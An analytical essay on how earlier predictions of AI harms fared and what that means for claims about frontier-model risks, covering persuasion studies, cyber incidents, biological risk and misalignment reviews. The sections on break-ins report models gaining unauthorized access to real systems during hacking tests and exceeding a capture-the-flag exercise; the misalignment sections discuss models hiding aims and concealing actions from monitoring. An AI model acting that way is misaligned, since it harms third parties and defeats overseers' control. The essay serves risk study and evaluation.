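Fraud and sexual deepfakes can each achieve their aim by targeting one person, whereas swinging an election usually requires changing thousands of votes. A fraudster keeps the money the victim sends, and someone who makes a sexual deepfake may want gratification, revenge or money.

A tailored scam message is profitable when

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that it works, *v* is the amount the criminal gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of sending it. Suppose a success brings in $1,000. If research and writing cost $5 per message, the criminal makes a profit only if more than one message in 200 works. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, one success in 20,000 is enough. A similar saving matters much less in elections, where distribution is the larger cost.

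Exposing a fake also helps less with sexual deepfakes and fraud than with political fakes. A false recording of a candidate loses much of its power once journalists reveal that it is fake, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that damage to a victim's reputation and relationships may persist because people often retain their first emotional reaction. In fraud cases, proving that a video call was fake does not recover the money.

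Investment scams fit this explanation badly. They accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI figures, or about 71%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says they are often long-term cons. The criminal may spend weeks winning a victim's trust, so these scams require a lot of persuasion. Some also begin with social media advertisements that many people must see before one responds. If AI fraud worked mainly because it needed little persuasion, it should have been concentrated in quick deceptions such as fake calls from relatives.

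A better explanation is that fraudsters can choose whom to persuade. If 100,000 people see an advertisement with a fake celebrity and 20 respond, the criminal can ignore everyone else and spend weeks on those 20. Persuasion can therefore be difficult on average and still profitable for criminals. An election campaign can also target receptive voters, but it needs enough of them to change the result. None of this shows that AI made the difference, since about 93% of the losses to investment scams in 2025 had no recorded connection to AI.

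Grok is also an awkward case because the scale of the harm depended on reach. A single image can harm someone without being widely seen, but here a large platform offered the tool and published the results, which increased the number of victims and made their humiliation public.

### How the predictions score

| Link | Sexual deepfakes | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, by 2017 for face swaps and 2019 for one-photo nudes | Yes. Voice cloning, video impersonation and tailored phishing all work |
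| Use | Widespread. Nearly all known deepfake videos in 2019 were pornographic | Yes, though criminals' use of AI is hard to detect |
| Reach | One viewer can be enough. Grok also gave the images a mass audience | One victim is enough. Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 |
| Damage | Clear for individual victims, though nobody has a reliable total | At least $893 million in reported losses involving AI. The amount AI caused is unknown |

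Chesney and Citron's prediction that sexual deepfakes would mostly harm women held up, although the abuse had begun before they wrote. Their prediction about blackmail is harder to judge because the surveys of threats do not show how many involved fakes. Brundage and colleagues' predictions about phishing and impersonation partly held up. Criminals use AI in these ways, but nobody has shown how much fraud it has added.

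Chesney and Citron made predictions about both sexual abuse and elections in the same article on deepfakes. Their prediction about sexual abuse came true on a large scale, but there is still no good evidence that a deepfake has changed an election result. The number of people each kind of fake has to affect can explain much of this difference, but their general skill as forecasters cannot, since they made both predictions.

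## What the record implies for current claims about frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People now claim that these models will manipulate opinion through conversation, help criminals break into computers, help terrorists make biological weapons, or act against their developers' wishes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

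The poor record of earlier predictions is a reason to doubt current figures about frontier models only if the old and new claims belong to the same reference class, the set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely a new one is.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of the argument, divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start to use the products, and eventually organizations and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so the full effects take decades. The history of AI propaganda fits this account, since the operators of DC Weekly adopted a language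 model almost four years after OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but replies that a slow start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but disagrees with them about danger, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not expect.

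Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that their argument about slow adoption applies to the economy and was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt new tools. On misuse, they argue separately that defenders can use the same technology and that society can become more resilient.

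Both sides therefore accept that some harms could arrive quickly. The four famous predictions are a good reference class for claims that AI will change what millions of people believe. They are a poor one for claims about a single attacker or a model acting on its own, because neither needs an audience to cause harm. Sexual deepfakes and fraud are closer matches, since they needed only one victim. But those harms are frequent and individually small, while a catastrophe would be rare and enormous. No past use of AI resembles a catastrophe, so no reference class gives a trustworthy estimate of how often one would occur.

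In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and advise them to prepare for effects that nobody can foresee. They do not use "normal" to predict that little will go wrong.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities were too low

Predictions about what AI would be able to do have a different record. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

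| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
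| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but gave the last of these only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.93², or 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1.

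The underestimation was common but not universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual 40.7%. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

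Forecasts of capability have therefore tended to be too low, while the famous forecasts of social harm were too high. The comparison is imperfect, because Todd's forecasts came from panels that answered set questions with dates, while the predictions of harm became famous partly because they were alarming. But the contrast fits the four links. Except in the case of filter bubbles, the feared capability usually arrived, and the predictions were wrong about its reach or the damage it would do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Those effects also depend on what people do with a capability once it exists.

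Doubting that AI will be able to do something is the weakest reason to dismiss a current claim about frontier models. Doubts about whether people will use the ability, whom it will reach and what damage will follow have held up much better.

### What four failures can show

Suppose, harshly, that all four famous predictions failed outright. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the 18th century, estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as

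(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of successes in *n* cases. With no successes in four cases, the estimate is 1/6, or 17%. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, one considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 52%. Someone who gave a present claim a 20% chance of coming true could keep that figure without contradicting the record.

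The interval is also too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent, random draws from one pool, which the four famous predictions are not. The estimate also depends on which cases are chosen. Adding sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, and counting both as successes, raises it to 3/8, or 38%, with an interval from about 10% to 71%.

False alarms are evidence about how much weight an alarm deserves. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible harms from AI will happen, and that experts raise the alarm for 90% of those 20, which makes 18 correct alarms. If they also raise it for 60% of the 80 harms that won't happen, they add 48 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is correct is 18 out of 66, or 27%. If they raise it for only 20% of those 80, there are 16 false alarms, and the chance is 18 out of 34, or 53%.

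So if experts often raise false alarms, the chance that any one alarm is right can fall by about half. It can't fall below the initial 20% unless experts are more likely to raise an alarm about something harmless than about something dangerous. Being wrong about deepfakes may make experts' later warnings less informative, but it isn't evidence that what they now warn about is safe.

Direct evidence can easily outweigh the reputation of the people raising the alarm. A test result that is five times as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not would raise the probability of harm from 27% to 65%. It is therefore useful to ask what evidence exists about each current claim besides the warnings.

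### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot has an advantage over a propaganda article because it can answer each objection as it comes up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again.

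Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still did not catch up.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were wrong.

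Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A remaining shift of about two points from one conversation of about 15 minutes is still large by the standards of political advertising, but Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have that conversation.

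Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues politics with users who haven't asked it to. They built a chatbot resembling popular commercial ones and had people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for eight more weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some users of an unaltered version had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

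The covert version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% interval for the covert effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment does not rule out a shift large enough to decide a close election.

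Limited exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. But a passing remark is also less persuasive than a long argument. The covert version increased the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, five times what the researchers found.

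Timing probably exaggerates the contrast, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but the effect of many covert remarks weeks later. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day, though the researchers caution that this group is not random. The experiment also covered only one issue, used restrained instructions, and has the same limits as the short experiments on social media feeds.

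A company that tried harder to sway users would risk being discovered. Users of the covert version were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. People also seldom give chatbots an opportunity to influence their politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

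There is no longer any reasonable doubt that frontier models can persuade people. Getting their output to a large audience is still hard, as it was with earlier models, so large covert shifts in public opinion are unlikely for now. The danger is greater where a conversation is already under way and one person's decision matters, as in fraud.

### Break-ins and software flaws

In four cases in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

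The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

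Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%, but that rate applies only to tests like this one, where Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public models and the testers had asked for an attack of some kind. Anthropic's own search found only four incidents in about 481 million records of model activity. That doesn't give a general rate either, because most of those records came from work in which the model could not reach an outside system.

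The break-ins are relevant to the "use" link. In earlier predictions, a person had to choose to misuse the technology, but here the models took harmful steps that nobody had requested. This is good evidence that autonomous action can replace a malicious user. It is much weaker evidence about damage, since none of the incidents approached a catastrophe.

Criminals can also use AI to find software flaws. Suppose that AI doubled the number of flaws recorded in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws would also double, from 700 to 1,400, despite the steady share. But a flaw is usually on record because someone reported it, which is the first step toward fixing it. Neither count measures money lost or hospitals disrupted, so these figures could not show whether attackers or defenders had gained more.

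Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic here. For years, anyone could download automated tools that find flaws faster than any person, yet these tools mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. This precedent is relevant to large technology companies but less reassuring for schools, hospitals and small public agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as poorly defended, because finding a flaw helps only once someone installs the repair.

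### Biological weapons

A biological attack would not need an audience to do harm, and a contagious disease would spread without further help from the attacker. The dispute is mostly about whether AI would make an attacker more capable. A model can explain a procedure, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill normally learned in a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can block these later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not AI supplied the instructions.

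A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a novice must complete four steps and has a 10% chance of succeeding at each, so the chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the chance at the information step to 90%, the overall chance becomes 9 in 10,000. If coaching from the model also raises the chance at the laboratory step to 50%, the overall chance becomes 45 in 10,000. Each novice would still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of successes among them would be 45 times as high.

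The best test of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work is a trial in which some novices use the model, others use only the internet, and both groups attempt real laboratory tasks. A written quiz tests only whether they can get the information. Even a laboratory trial can easily miss a real effect if it has too few participants. If 5% of unaided novices complete the work and a model doubles that to 10%, researchers need about 440 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A null result from a trial with 50 people in each group would be weak evidence that models do not help.

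Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block requests for help with them. The gap is not evidence that anyone exploited it, but Anthropic cannot treat the absence of reported misuse as proof that its filters worked.

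### Misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The worst fear is that a capable model would hide such aims until people could no longer control it. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

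The reason for judging the risk low matters more than the judgment itself. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, the judgment may stop being true within the next model or two, since capability is the one part of the path to harm that forecasters have repeatedly expected to arrive later than it did. A judgment based on proven safeguards could hold for longer.

The same doubt applies to AI that speeds up AI research, which could make capabilities grow even faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

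Outsiders can check only part of this. A related investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

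There is evidence of misaligned models doing things that nobody wanted, but none of a model causing catastrophic harm. The famous predictions about media provide almost no guidance on how likely such behavior is to lead to such harm.

### Two decisions to hold back a model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The decision resembles OpenAI's nine-month delay of GPT-2, which many researchers later treated as a false alarm.

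The evidence behind the two decisions is very different. In 2019 OpenAI could only imagine how people might misuse its model. By November 2026 Anthropic had actual incidents to draw on, because Claude models had broken into real systems, though Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay in training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

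A pause by one company gains little time unless its model is far ahead or its rivals also wait. Two students copied GPT-2 within about six months. Few groups could afford to copy a frontier model today, but rival companies train their own, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can obtain.

A pause on release also addresses only some of the danger. It keeps a model away from criminals but not from the company's own staff, who may give it more access than any customer would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from most forms of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than outside it. The delay in training is more relevant to that risk because it also keeps the next model from staff for a while.

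If nothing terrible happens while the models stay private, comparable models from other companies could help show whether the pause prevented any harm. The pause will look justified if criminals do serious damage with those models, and the fear will look exaggerated if a year of open access to equally capable models brings little harm.

### When a low probability justifies precaution

In the example of the boy who cried wolf, raising the alarm was worthwhile above a 10% chance of a wolf. That calculation assumed that the villagers' response would save the sheep. Precautions against AI usually remove only part of a risk, so a precaution is worthwhile on average when

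*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of that probability that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and might prevent a loss of $100 billion. If the probability of the loss is 5%, the delay has to remove at least a fifth of the risk to be worth its cost. If the probability is 50% but rivals release equivalent models a week later, the delay may remove almost none of the risk and not be worth its cost. People who argue about AI policy mostly dispute how likely the loss is, although the estimate of how much risk a delay would remove is often the weaker part of the case.

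The formula can also be abused, because a large enough *L* can justify any measure against any danger, however fanciful. Anyone who invokes a catastrophe therefore needs independent evidence for both *p* and *r*, such as a successful break-in or a measured effect of the safeguard. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions on AI companies burden people who have done nothing wrong and block beneficial uses, so the restrictions need stronger justification when a less restrictive measure would work. They prefer to repair vulnerable systems and screen dangerous materials, which helps no matter whose model an attacker uses.

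That is a good argument against relying on secrecy to prevent misuse. It applies less well to misalignment inside a laboratory, because the company that builds the model is also the first that could lose control of it.

Whether people can recover from a mistake also matters. Society could wait for evidence about filter bubbles because platforms can change a feed after researchers find a problem, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that way. A harm that would be both irreversible and sudden justifies precautions at a lower probability than a gradual one does, since there may be no later chance to act on better evidence.

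### What a risk claim must state

Anthropic's risk report contains claims such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Readers have to guess what probability such wording means, a problem Sherman Kent encountered in 1951. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about safety are generally too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Many warnings from the companies' critics are also too imprecise to test.

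A claim that people can score later needs six elements.

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| An event with a minimum size | A cyberattack that costs organizations at least $1 billion in total |
| The role of AI | An AI agent carried out most of the steps without human direction |
| A deadline | By December 31, 2028 |
| A probability | 15% |
| The conditions assumed | Companies keep releasing models at the 2026 rate |
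| Who decides, and from what evidence | A named government agency's published investigation |

The survey by Saeri and colleagues meets more of these requirements than most claims about AI. It gives probabilities, a five-year deadline, and thresholds for deaths and financial losses. But a risk could also count as catastrophic because of damage that can't be measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy, and two observers might disagree about whether that had happened. The probabilities also assume that organizations add no new precautions, so if they do add some, the experts can say that the forecast no longer applies.

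The survey as a whole is still partly testable. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number that do is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are independent. If none has caused one by the end of 2030, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. It will not be conclusive, because the risks overlap, and a single precaution or lucky escape could keep several of them from causing a catastrophe.

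Claims about very rare events need evidence beyond the absence of a catastrophe, which provides almost no information about the risk. If the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%. If it is 5% a year, the chance is still 60%, so a decade without one is consistent with either figure.

Forecasters can make their claims testable sooner by also predicting smaller events that should come first if they are right. People who expect AI to escape human control and people who don't could each forecast how many unauthorized break-ins models will commit in the next year, how many of those the developers' monitoring will catch, and how often a model will try to conceal what it did. These events are common enough to score both sides' forecasts within a year or two, provided that companies publish the incidents.
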